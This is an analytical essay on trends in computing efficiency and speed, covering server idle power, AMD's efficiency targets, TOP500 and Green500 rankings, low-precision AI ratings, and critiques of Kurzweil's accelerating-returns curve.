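Later data show how quickly the gains from lower idle power can run out. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024) analysed 676 benchmark results for servers with Intel and AMD processors. In 2006 an idle server drew 70.1% as much power as a fully loaded one, on average. That fell to 15.7% in 2017, then rose to 25.7% in 2024. For a server that idles nearly all the time, the fall added about 2.2 extra doublings of efficiency, and the rise has reversed about a third of that gain. The rise came mainly from Intel's systems, while AMD's idle power fell slightly as a share of full-load power. Tröpgen and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suspect that servers with more cores run more background tasks, which keep waking them up. The results come from manufacturers, who choose which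 systems to submit.

### AMD's efficiency goals

AMD has set three efficiency goals since 2014, each with a different measure.

| Period | Target | What AMD measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25-fold | Typical-use efficiency of mobile processors | 31.7-fold |
| 2020–2025 | 30-fold | Calculation speed per watt of a server node | 38-fold |
| 2024–2030 | 20-fold | A performance index per watt for a whole rack | about 4-fold by mid-2026 |

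A chart that joined the first two results would show efficiency rising about 1,200-fold in eleven years, ten times as much as under Koomey's law at its original pace. But half of the line would be based on mostly idle laptops and the other half on servers multiplying matrices.

For the second goal, a node consisted of four accelerators and a host processor. AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* explains that the company divided the node's speed at matrix multiplication by its rated power, using 64-bit numbers for scientific computing and mostly 16-bit numbers for AI training. AMD also adjusted for idle time and overheads such as cooling, then weighted the two kinds of work by the electricity it expected each to use in 2025, which gave AI about 87% of the weight.

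AMD said it next switched from measuring nodes to measuring racks because node-level gains "won't keep pace" as demand grows. There is also a technical argument for the switch: large AI models run across many accelerators at once, so memory and network speed matter as well as calculation speed. AMD expects the biggest savings across the whole system. The rack index therefore combines calculation, memory and network speed. Calculation speed counts for 70% of the training score but only 35% of the score for inference (using a trained model), where memory bandwidth counts for half.

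In its index, AMD also assumes that AI developers will keep moving to shorter number formats, with 16-bit operations falling from 66% of inference work in 2024 to 15% in 2026 as 8-bit and 4-bit operations replace them. If a chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit operations four times as fast, the new mix would speed up the average inference calculation by about 75% on the same hardware. This is useful if the models work equally well with shorter numbers, but it doesn't help scientists who need 64-bit calculations.

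The two most recent goals overlap by a year, so their measures can be compared directly. Between 2024 and 2025, AMD replaced the MI300X accelerator with the MI355X in both series. The node measure rose 34%, while the rack measure rose 70%. One year is limited evidence, but growth of 34% a year would produce less than a sixfold gain by 2030, far short of 20-fold.

AMD set the target for the rack measure in advance, as it did with its earlier goals, but later updated the index's weights in its 2026 financial year. AMD states that the 4-fold result is partly a modelled estimate because full measurements of its newest accelerator were not yet available. Koomey's role has also changed, because AMD commissioned him to analyse the data and help refine the method.

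AMD's most striking illustration uses yet another unit, the number of racks. AMD expects about two racks in 2030 to train a typical AI model in two weeks, the same time that 570 racks took in 2024. The electricity needed falls only 20-fold, from 9 GWh to 450 MWh. These figures imply an average of 47 kilowatts for each 2024 rack and about 670 kilowatts for each 2030 rack. The 285-fold drop in racks therefore reflects a 20-fold gain in efficiency and a roughly 14-fold rise in power per rack. A year earlier, AMD's comparison was 275 racks to less than one.

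### Supercomputers and AI accelerators

The Green500 is a public record of efficiency at full load. It ranks the supercomputers on the TOP500 list by their speed per watt on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves linear equations with 64-bit numbers. The unit is gigaflops per watt, or billions of calculations per joule.

The best Green500 score rose from 4.5 in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). That is a doubling about every 2.6 years, the same as Koomey and Naffziger's figure for computers after 2000. Progress has since been much slower. In TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), the leader was KAIROS, a French machine that scored 73.28. That is a gain of 12% in about three years, and at that rate doubling would take more than 15 years.

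The record holder, KAIROS, is also not representative of large machines. It draws 46 kilowatts and ranks only 446th for speed, and small systems have a slight advantage in efficiency. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, reached 60.9 gigaflops per watt, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

Efficiency may have stalled partly because few new systems have entered the rankings. None of the ten most efficient machines in June 2026 used Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin processors, and TOP500 (2026) reports that only 27 new systems joined the main list in November, the fewest ever. Much of the recent progress in accelerators has also come from shorter number formats, which do not improve HPL scores.

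AI chips have improved faster on measures suited to AI work. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled about every two years. In a 16-bit format, Nvidia's H100 reached up to 1,400 gigaflops per watt and Meta's MTIA up to 2,100. Supercomputers built around the H100 reach about 68 gigaflops per watt on the Green500. This twentyfold gap is partly due to the different number formats and partly because Epoch AI's figure is a single chip's peak rating, while the Green500 measures a whole computer running a workload.

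The trend also depends on which chips are counted. An earlier Epoch AI study found that energy efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for graphics processors designed for AI and every 2.7 years for general ones. Epoch's newer figure, which covers only leading chips and includes Google's TPUs, is faster, at about 29-fold per decade. That is still slower than the original Koomey's law, at 76-fold per decade.

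Hardware efficiency is improving more slowly than demand for computing is growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, while hardware efficiency was improving by about 40% a year. Together, these rates imply that the computing speed used for a frontier training run grew about 2.8-fold a year. Measured in doublings, better efficiency accounted for about a third of that growth and extra electricity for the rest.

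Existing chip technology may not have many doublings left. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a typical estimate of about 100 femtojoules per operation as the energy floor for conventional transistors (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Based on their 16-bit ratings, the H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation and MTIA about 480. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would go from MTIA's level to the floor in less than five years. The floor must depend on the kind of operation, though, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit ones. The paper still gives the doubling time of Koomey's law as 1.57 years and says the trend might not hold for long, although Koomey himself dates the slowdown to about 2000.

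## Supercomputer rankings and lower-precision arithmetic

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by their speed on one benchmark, High-Performance Linpack (HPL). Its editors kept that benchmark when progress slowed, so the slowdown is visible in their figures. Meanwhile, makers of AI chips began to quote speeds for lower-precision arithmetic, and those speeds have grown much faster.

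### What HPL measures

The TOP500's founders wanted measured speeds instead of manufacturers' claims, and in the early 1990s Linpack had by far the most published results of any suitable benchmark. According to *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), Linpack's main rival had enough results to rank only 40% of the systems.

HPL solves n linear equations in n unknowns, written Ax = b. The matrix A has n² entries, nearly all of them non-zero, and the computer stores each as a 64-bit number, which is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. It factorises A into two triangular matrices, L and U, and then finds x by simple substitution. The score is

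speed = (2n³/3 + 2n²) / time

When n is 10 million, the matrix fills 800 terabytes of memory. A machine running at one exaflop (10¹⁸ calculations per second, or 1,000 petaflops) solves the problem in about 11 minutes.

The operation count in the score is calculated from this formula rather than measured during the run. An algorithm that needed fewer operations would therefore get credit for operations it never performed, so the editors forbid such algorithms. As a result, the list measures progress in hardware but not in algorithms.

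HPL was a decent guide to the rate of progress of the best scientific programs from 1993 to 2014, although critics often object that real programs run much more slowly than HPL. Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's top machine with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific applications on supercomputers. Over that period, HPL speeds grew 89% a year and the winners' speeds 85%. The two series have a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale, but, as with the R² of Koomey's trend line, a high value is weak evidence when growth is this large. The ratio of the winners' speeds to HPL speeds is better evidence. It averaged about half and ranged from 14% to 160%, with little trend over the two decades.

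### Three series and one break

The editors track the speed of the fastest machine, the speed of the machine in 500th place and the sum of all 500. The top speed jumps whenever a government finishes a flagship machine. The sum also depends heavily on a few systems, with the top five now supplying 38% of it. The speed in 500th place rises only when many owners install faster machines, so it is the best of the three measures of general progress.

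The performance of the 500th-ranked supercomputer grew about 90% a year until 2008, then about 55% a year before slowing again. It was 117.8 teraflops (0.118 petaflops) in November 2013, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013), and had reached 2.857 petaflops by November 2026.

| Period | Growth of place 500 per year | Doubling time | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2008 | 90% | 1.1 years | about 600-fold |
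| 2008 to about 2014 | 55% | 1.6 years | about 80-fold |
| November 2013–November 2026 | 28% | 2.8 years | about 12-fold |

If growth had stayed at 55% a year after November 2013, the 500th-ranked machine would now reach about 35 petaflops. In June 2026, a machine needed only 21.85 petaflops to rank 100th.

The other two series have done somewhat better since 2013:

| Series | November 2013 | November 2026 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
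|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 33.86 petaflops | 2,198 petaflops | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Sum | 250 petaflops | 19,570 petaflops | 40% | 2.1 years |

The November 2026 values for the sum and 500th place come from *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Guancha. The leader is LineShine, a Chinese machine that entered the list in June. The sum rose 31% in a year, but would have risen 16% without LineShine.

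The sum rose only about 4.5% in the second half of that year. The editors had already described growth as "at a historical low" in June 2014, after a six-month rise of about 10%, according to The Register's *Supercomputing speed growth hits 'historical low' in new TOP500 list*.

### Machine size and service life

The end of Dennard scaling is an obvious suspect for the break in 2008, but Strohmaier and colleagues found a different main cause. They looked at new systems without accelerators or other special processors and separated the speed of each processor from the number of processors per machine. Speed per processor grew 45% a year both before and after the break, because extra cores made up for stagnant clock rates. The number of processors per machine had been growing 29% a year, and after 2008 it grew only 7%. Multiplying the two rates comes close to the growth in place 500:

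before 2008: 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87

after 2008: 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55

Until 2008, supercomputers improved faster than their chips because each new machine contained more chips. Growth in transistors per package is similar, since part of the gain comes from using more silicon. Budgets and electricity supplies limit how long machines can keep growing this way. Tighter budgets are a plausible reason for the change in 2008, but Strohmaier and colleagues had no cost data to test this. Electricity use has grown. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, compared with 17.8 for Tianhe-2, the leader in November 2013, and is 65 times as fast.

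They also expected a further slowdown once individual processors began improving more slowly. That fits the later fall in growth to 28% a year, although nobody has published the same breakdown for recent lists.

Owners now keep their machines for much longer, too. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems on each list were new, enough to replace the whole list in 16 months. The November 2025 list had 45 new systems, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), and the November 2026 list had 27. At 27 per list, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

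### Machines that never enter the list

A machine appears on the list only if its owner runs HPL and submits the result, and the owners of many large AI clusters don't. ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights* suggests that they are too busy. On a large system, it can take engineers a week or more to find and exclude slow parts of the machine and tune the benchmark's settings, and the company could have used that time to train a model.

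Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 67 teraflops for 64-bit matrix arithmetic, so 15 million of them would have a combined peak of about 1,000 exaflops, some 50 times the sum of the TOP500. That is an upper limit, because many of the chips behind the estimate are much slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic. Still, most of the world's new computing hardware is clearly missing from the list. The TOP500's editors say that growth has moved to "AI factories".

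China's participation has also shrunk, from 63 systems on the list in November 2013 to 18 now, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500 notes that LineShine is the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017 and that China reported no other big system.

The benchmark is the same as in 1993, but the sample of machines has changed, which changes what the rankings measure. The break in 2008 is solid evidence of a slowdown because it came before the AI boom. The recent figures cover scientific computing and a minority of commercial machines, so they are weak evidence about computing as a whole.

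### Solving the same equations with shorter numbers

Computers can often reach a 64-bit answer while doing most of the work with shorter numbers. HPL-MxP, a companion to HPL, measures how fast a machine can do this. It works as follows:

1. The computer rounds the entries of A to a shorter format, typically 16 bits, which keeps about three decimal digits.
2. It factorises the rounded matrix into L and U. This step takes about 2n³/3 operations, nearly all of the work.
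3. It uses L and U to find a rough solution x.
4. Using the original matrix and 64-bit numbers, it calculates the residual r = b − Ax, which shows how far x is from satisfying the equations.
5. It uses L and U again to estimate the correction d for which Ad = r, and replaces x with x + d.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until x is as accurate as HPL requires.

If each correction makes the error 1,000 times smaller, an error of one part in a thousand falls to one in 10¹⁵ after four rounds. Each round takes about 4n² operations. With n at 10 million, that is less than a millionth of the work of factorising the matrix. (The benchmark uses a more robust way of finding the corrections, but the principle is the same.)

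The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, including the corrections. A machine that scores 10 exaflops therefore solves the equations as fast as a machine running at 10 exaflops with 64-bit numbers throughout. But HPL-MxP uses a matrix that is easy to factorise in low precision. With a harder matrix, the corrections can converge slowly or fail, so the score is an optimistic guide to speed on other problems.

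### Results for the same machines

A third benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), represents simulations in which each point interacts only with its neighbours, as in models of heat flow or structural stress, so nearly all the entries in the matrix are zero. *New Benchmark Could Shake Up TOP500 Rankings* (Trader, 2013) reports that Michael Heroux and Jack Dongarra, who proposed HPCG in 2013, argued that HPL had become "increasingly unreliable as a true measure of system performance" for many applications. They also thought that designing machines for HPL could lead to the wrong choices for real programs.

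The table gives results in petaflops from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which covers the June list. The ten fastest machines on HPL were the same in November.

| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPCG | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 7,923 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 16,700 | 17.4 | 9.2 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 11,400 | 14.1 | 8.4 | 1.0% |
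| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 11,600 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 2,000 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 135 | 3,300 | 3.8 | 24.4 | 2.8% |

LineShine leads on HPL and HPCG but comes fourth on HPL-MxP. It uses only general-purpose processors because US export controls blocked access to American graphics processors. CHIE-4, which SoftBank built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is 21st on HPL but seventh on HPL-MxP. Fugaku, ninth on HPL, has less than half Aurora's HPL speed but almost three times its HPCG score.

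HPCG scores are low because memory can't supply data as fast as the processor can use it. In HPL, each entry of the matrix takes part in millions of operations, so the processor can reuse data it has already fetched. In HPCG, each entry needs only a multiplication and an addition per pass. According to Dongarra (2026), LineShine's processor can do 60.3 trillion 64-bit calculations a second but can fetch only about 4 terabytes a second from its fast memory. At 8 bytes per number and two operations on each, the chip can do about one trillion calculations a second, or 1.7% of its peak. The whole machine reaches 0.8% of its peak, partly because it also has to look up where the non-zero entries are and pass data between chips.

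The three benchmarks therefore suit different users. HPL represents large, dense calculations such as some quantum simulations, and HPCG represents many simulations in engineering and climate science. HPL-MxP most resembles AI training, which consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication, though the benchmark isn't an AI program.

### AI exaflops

Manufacturers' announcements usually give a peak rating, which is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by their clock rate. This rating depends heavily on the number format. Dongarra reports that LineShine's processor can do 60.3 trillion calculations a second with 64-bit numbers, 120.6 trillion with 32-bit numbers and 241.2 trillion with 16-bit numbers. LineShine as a whole could therefore be advertised at 2.7, 5.5 or 10.9 exaflops.

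Sparsity can double a chip's advertised speed again. A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and developers can often set many of them to zero with little harm. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half of the multiplications if two weights in every group of four are zero. The advertised speed counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Models without this pattern of zeros don't get the speedup.

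The gap between low-precision and 64-bit ratings is wider on AI chips than on LineShine's. The H100's rating rises from 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic to 989 in 16-bit, 1,979 in 8-bit and 3,958 in 8-bit with sparsity, 59 times the 64-bit figure.

When Nvidia announced the German supercomputer JUPITER in 2023, the company promised more than 90 exaflops for AI and one exaflop for scientific computing. JUPITER has about 24,000 processors similar to the H100, so the AI figure matches their combined 8-bit peak with sparsity. JUPITER has reached 1.000 exaflops on HPL and 7.9 on HPL-MxP. All three figures are correct, but a chart that put JUPITER's 90 exaflops next to an older machine's HPL score would overstate the growth in 64-bit speed about 90-fold.

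### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that the speed of a single Nvidia chip at AI inference had grown about a thousandfold in ten years, from roughly 4 trillion operations a second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. He attributed the gain to four factors, which multiply to 1,000.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
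|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1,000 | 10.0 |

The factor of 16 comes from the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so numbers a quarter as long need about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Complex instructions help because a chip uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, often more than it uses for the arithmetic. A single instruction that performs a small matrix multiplication spreads that energy over many operations.

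Shorter formats and sparsity account for half of the doublings. The other two factors together gave about a 31-fold increase, equivalent to doubling every two years. One of them, manufacturing, is the closest to Moore's law and contributed only a 2.5-fold increase over several process nodes.

The TOP500 can be used to check this, because both chips have run HPL. Titan, an American machine with 18,688 K20X chips, scored 17.59 petaflops in 2012, or 0.94 teraflops per chip. Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100s, entered the list in 2023 with 561.2 petaflops, or 39 teraflops per chip. That is a 41-fold gain on a fixed measure in 11 years, again a doubling about every two years. Part of it came from higher power, since an H100 draws up to 700 watts and a K20X 235. The rest of the thousandfold gain in Nvidia's chips, beyond this 41-fold increase, came from changing the kind of arithmetic.

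### Whether the two series can be joined

Neural networks don't need 64-bit numbers, which is the usual defence of low-precision figures. A network's output depends on sums of thousands of terms, in which rounding errors partly cancel, and training adjusts the weights to compensate for many of the errors that remain. For someone training a model, a chip that does 16 times as many 8-bit operations is much faster, provided the model turns out as good.

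AI speeds can't necessarily continue the older series, because many scientific programs subtract nearly equal numbers, and low-precision rounding can erase the difference. With only three digits, for example, 1.0004 and 1.0001 both round to 1.00. People who used the TOP500 to judge progress in simulation couldn't use a machine's 8-bit rating for the same purpose.

The same machines have run both HPL and HPL-MxP, which gives the overlap a statistical office would want for linking two series. But the ratio between a machine's two scores ranges from 3.6 to 24.4, so no single link factor could join the series. The two benchmarks also rank the machines differently. It is better to keep them as separate series, as the TOP500's editors do.

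Forecasters have another reason to separate gains from lower precision from other gains in speed, because numbers can't keep getting shorter. Going from 32 bits to 8 took two halvings, and chips already support 4-bit formats. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit, and AI models would probably lose accuracy well before then.

*ISC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) describes a proposal for Fugaku's successor that multiplies three gains: 10 to 20-fold from better hardware, 2 to 8-fold from mixed precision or emulation, and 10 to 25-fold from neural networks that replace parts of a simulation. The combined gain of 200 to 4,000-fold would make the new machine "effectively equivalent" to one running at 88 to 1,700 exaflops. The hardware gain alone would raise Fugaku's HPL score to only 4 to 9 exaflops. Lockwood finds the approach realistic but says that scientists would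 have to redefine their measures of success. The largest factor is the least certain, because a neural network trained on past simulations may fail on conditions unlike those in its training data.

### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Engineers can also use low-precision hardware to do 64-bit arithmetic. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each 64-bit number into several short slices, much as a person multiplies 4,327 by 6,518 one digit at a time. The chip multiplies the slices exactly on its fast low-precision units and adds up the results.

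A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, which fill eight slices of seven bits each. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of another would take 64 products, but 28 of them affect only digits beyond the end of the answer, so 36 are enough. Emulation is therefore faster, before overheads, if the chip does 8-bit arithmetic more than 36 times as fast as 64-bit. On the H100 the ratio is about 30, so this version would be slightly slower than the chip's own 64-bit units. On the Blackwell chips in CHIE-4 it is more than 100, so emulation could be almost three times as fast before overheads. Newer variants need about half as many products, few enough to make emulation faster on the H100 too. However, numbers in the same row of a matrix share a scale, so rows that mix very large and very small values need extra slices to stay accurate.

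Iterative refinement works only for problems like solving equations, where the computer can check and correct its answer. Emulation replaces the multiplication itself, so it can speed up any program that spends most of its time multiplying large matrices. It would barely speed up HPCG, which is limited by memory.

The TOP500's rules forbid using the Ozaki scheme, which emulates 64-bit arithmetic with lower-precision operations, in HPL. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, thinks this makes little sense, because the scheme can give an equally accurate answer much faster. The argument is strong, since a user who needs 64-bit accuracy has no reason to care which circuits produced it. Allowing emulation would correct the measure more than it would artificially keep the trend going. But it would also cause a one-time jump in the scores of machines with AI chips, which readers would mistake for growth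 unless the editors published scores with and without emulation for several years.

The question is becoming more urgent as chipmakers design separate chips for the two markets. ADMIN Magazine reports that AMD is making the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for 64-bit work. If the rules stay as they are, machines built from AI chips will do poorly on HPL or stay off the list, and the TOP500 will cover an even smaller share of the world's computing. The decision will soon pass from the founding editors to a wider group. Lockwood reports that SIGHPC, the supercomputing branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, is taking over the list, with the surviving founders on its steering committee.

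## Kurzweil's curve across five computing technologies

Ray Kurzweil's chart of progress in computing starts in about 1900, while most others start around 1960 with the integrated circuit. Kurzweil plots calculations per second per $1,000 on a log axis, and a single line runs through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he calls Moore's law "just one of these paradigms". If he is right, computing can keep getting cheaper after transistors stop shrinking.

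### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the cascade of S-curves with his law of accelerating returns. As improvement in one technology slows, the pressure to replace it grows, and a successor arrives. People also use each generation of computers to design the next, so the overall curve grows faster than exponentially.

Faster-than-exponential growth curves upwards on a log axis. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil says computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. These rates correspond to 10-fold, 32-fold and 1,024-fold growth per decade.

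The appendix also has a mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computation. Kurzweil assumes that V = c₁W and that knowledge grows in proportion to V, so

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which gives W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

This is an ordinary exponential with a fixed doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, he adds that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, at some rate r. Then

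dW/dt = k e^(rt) W, which gives ln(W/W₀) = (k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

The logarithm of W now grows exponentially, so the line on the chart bends upwards.

The case for the law rests on the data rather than the model, because nobody can measure W and the model's result depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. If V grew only with the square root of W, the first equation would make knowledge grow roughly with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. The extra term also can't last, since spending on computing can't outgrow the economy forever.

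### Moravec's machines and his formula

Much of the data comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 by the millions of instructions per second (MIPS) that $1,000 bought. He estimated a thousandfold gain over hand calculation from 1900 to 1940 and a further millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, which imply doubling times of four years and two years. By the 1990s, he estimated, the doubling time was about one year.

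Kurzweil's source notes, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, list Moravec's file alongside museum chronologies, an army history of early computers and old issues of PC Magazine. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson writes in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that the curve plots only the machines with the best price-performance of their day. One of the earliest is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed but never built. Another is the tabulator used in the 1890 US census, which could count punched cards but not subtract, multiply or divide.

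To compare such different machines, Moravec defined computing power as the information that a machine handles per second. Nordhaus gives the formula:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is larger for machines with more memory and longer numbers.

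Nordhaus describes a person with one unit of computing power as someone who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80, so the average operation takes about 16 seconds. A 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer he tested averaged about 0.35 billionths of a second. That makes the Dell 46 billion times as fast, but Moravec's formula rates it at 470 billion times the person's power. The other factor of ten must come from memory and word length. A factor of ten hardly matters in a total of 470 billion, but it could matter a great deal before the Second World War, when, by Nordhaus's estimate, calculating machines were only about ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.

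Inflation is less of a problem. US consumer prices rose about 20-fold in the twentieth century, so a chart in unadjusted dollars would understate the improvement by four or five doublings. Kurzweil's later charts use constant dollars. Nordhaus adjusts with the general price index for US output and finds that computing became 7.1 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, or 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. The extra factor of ten adds only about three doublings in 156 years.

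### Nordhaus's series and the break in the 1940s

Nordhaus's series is the best check on the curve, though it isn't completely independent, because some of his figures for hand calculation come from Moravec. He collected data on 253 devices and fitted a separate trend to the price of computing power in each period. The table converts his rates of price decline into doubling times for computing per dollar.

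| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 116 years |
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

The first figure is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all before 1945. Even at the fast end of the usual margin of error, the doubling time is 27 years. A statistical test put the most likely date of the break at 1944 but could not rule out neighbouring years.

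The data for early machines are poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Doubling every three years from 1900 to 1940 would have meant a 10,000-fold gain, at least a hundred times what his best pre-war machines achieved. Even errors of a factor of three are too small to reconcile the data with a smooth curve.

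Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree partly because their measures include different costs. Kurzweil divides speed by the price of the machine, while Nordhaus also counts the cost of running it, including labour. Before the war, most calculators needed a clerk to enter the numbers. In a 1909 comparison by the Burroughs company, a clerk with an adding machine finished in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. A cheaper adding machine would not have made the clerk faster, so Kurzweil's measure could rise with little benefit to an office.

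The switch from relays to vacuum tubes also looks like a jump. *cpu performance*, a table of historical machines, lists the Harvard Mark I of 1944 at $442,686 and ENIAC, a year later, at $487,000, but gives ENIAC a speed rating about 180 times as high. At one doubling every two years, that gain would take about 15 years. Both were one-off machines, so their prices are only a rough guide, but the difference in speed is too large for that to matter much.

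The evidence therefore supports a break in the 1940s followed by six decades of very fast and uneven growth. After the war, Nordhaus's rates are close to Kurzweil's, with the price of computing halving about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and every 1.1 years after that. But progress slowed for 30 years before speeding up around 1985, which doesn't look like steady acceleration. Growth before 1945 was so slow that the electromechanical machines add almost nothing to the case for a trend across five technologies.

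### Tuomi on doubling times

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the popular versions of Moore's law. Tuomi found that transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors had doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Processor speed in MIPS took more than three years to double. All of these doubling times are longer than the popular figure of 18 months.

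Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid" goes too far. By his own figures, Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or about one every two years, as Moore forecast in 1975. Tuomi's trend lines are slower partly because he included the many variants of each processor family, whereas Moore was tracking the most complex chips. His last trend line also stops before Intel moved large caches onto the processor die.

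Tuomi also tested the price version, in which computer prices halve every 18 months, a fall of 37% a year. Studies up to the early 1990s had found that prices, adjusted for quality, fell 20 to 30% a year. He converts this to halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 or 30% a year. Prices that fall 20% a year halve in 37 months, and prices that fall 30% a year halve in 23. Both corrected times are closer to 18 months but still longer. Desktop computer prices fell faster than 37% a year in the late 1990s, at 41% a year according to Tuomi's sources.

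Emerson (2003), in *Technological Acceleration*, announced that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate at Stanford that year. In a written reply, Kurzweil argued that price-performance was the right measure and a broader one than the number of transistors on a chip. This is a fair defence of his own curve, which had never counted transistors. But it doesn't answer Tuomi's criticism of Moore's law, because it switches to a different measure from the one in dispute, and it leaves the evidence on prices unaddressed.

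Kurzweil (2007) used the cost of a transistor cycle, one tick of one transistor, whereas Tuomi's sources had measured the price of whole computers. Kurzweil said that this cost had halved every 1.1 years, and that other improvements in design brought the halving time down to a year.

Nordhaus's figures largely explain the difference. Kurzweil was nearly right about the price of computation, and Tuomi about the price of computers. The price of computing power halved about every 14 months between 1990 and 2002, while the US government's index for personal computers implies a halving time of 29 months between 1990 and 2004. Computer prices fell more slowly because they also covered drives, ports, software and assembly, which got cheaper more slowly than computation. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop.

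Neither price measures how much faster people could get their work done. Tuomi quotes Moore's complaint that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz Pentium with Windows 95 than they had on a 60-megahertz machine with Windows 3.1.

### Lanier on chosen milestones

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised a different objection two years before Tuomi. In *Postscript Re* (2000), he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves". He wrote that a pessimist could do the same with space exploration by starting with Sputnik and Apollo and ending with failed missions to Mars. Lanier also complained that Kurzweil blended varied phenomena into one category, for example by treating chips as the fifth phase of a single process.

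Lanier was criticizing two kinds of chart at once. The computing chart has a unit, so other people can choose their own set of machines and check it. Kurzweil offered such a check in 2007, when he showed Moravec's chart and said that it had different computers but "the same progression". But Kurzweil's source notes list Moravec's data, so the two charts partly share their sources. Nordhaus's series is a better test, and it suggests that Lanier's objection fails after 1945, when hundreds of machines show similar growth. The objection holds before 1945, because there are few machines and the choice among them matters.

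The other kind of chart plots milestones in the history of life and technology, from the Cambrian explosion to modern inventions, as a "countdown" to a future singularity. These milestones have no common unit of measurement. Critics accused Kurzweil of choosing events to fit the trend. He later responded by combining 15 lists of key events by different authors, and the intervals between events still shrank towards the present.

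Adding more lists doesn't solve the problem if everyone remembers recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each gap is half the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line on the chart's two log axes. A historian with the same habit in 1900 would have produced the same line, counting down to 1900. Lanier points out that someone in the 1960s could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement on a curve of moral progress that seemed to reach a singularity around 1969.

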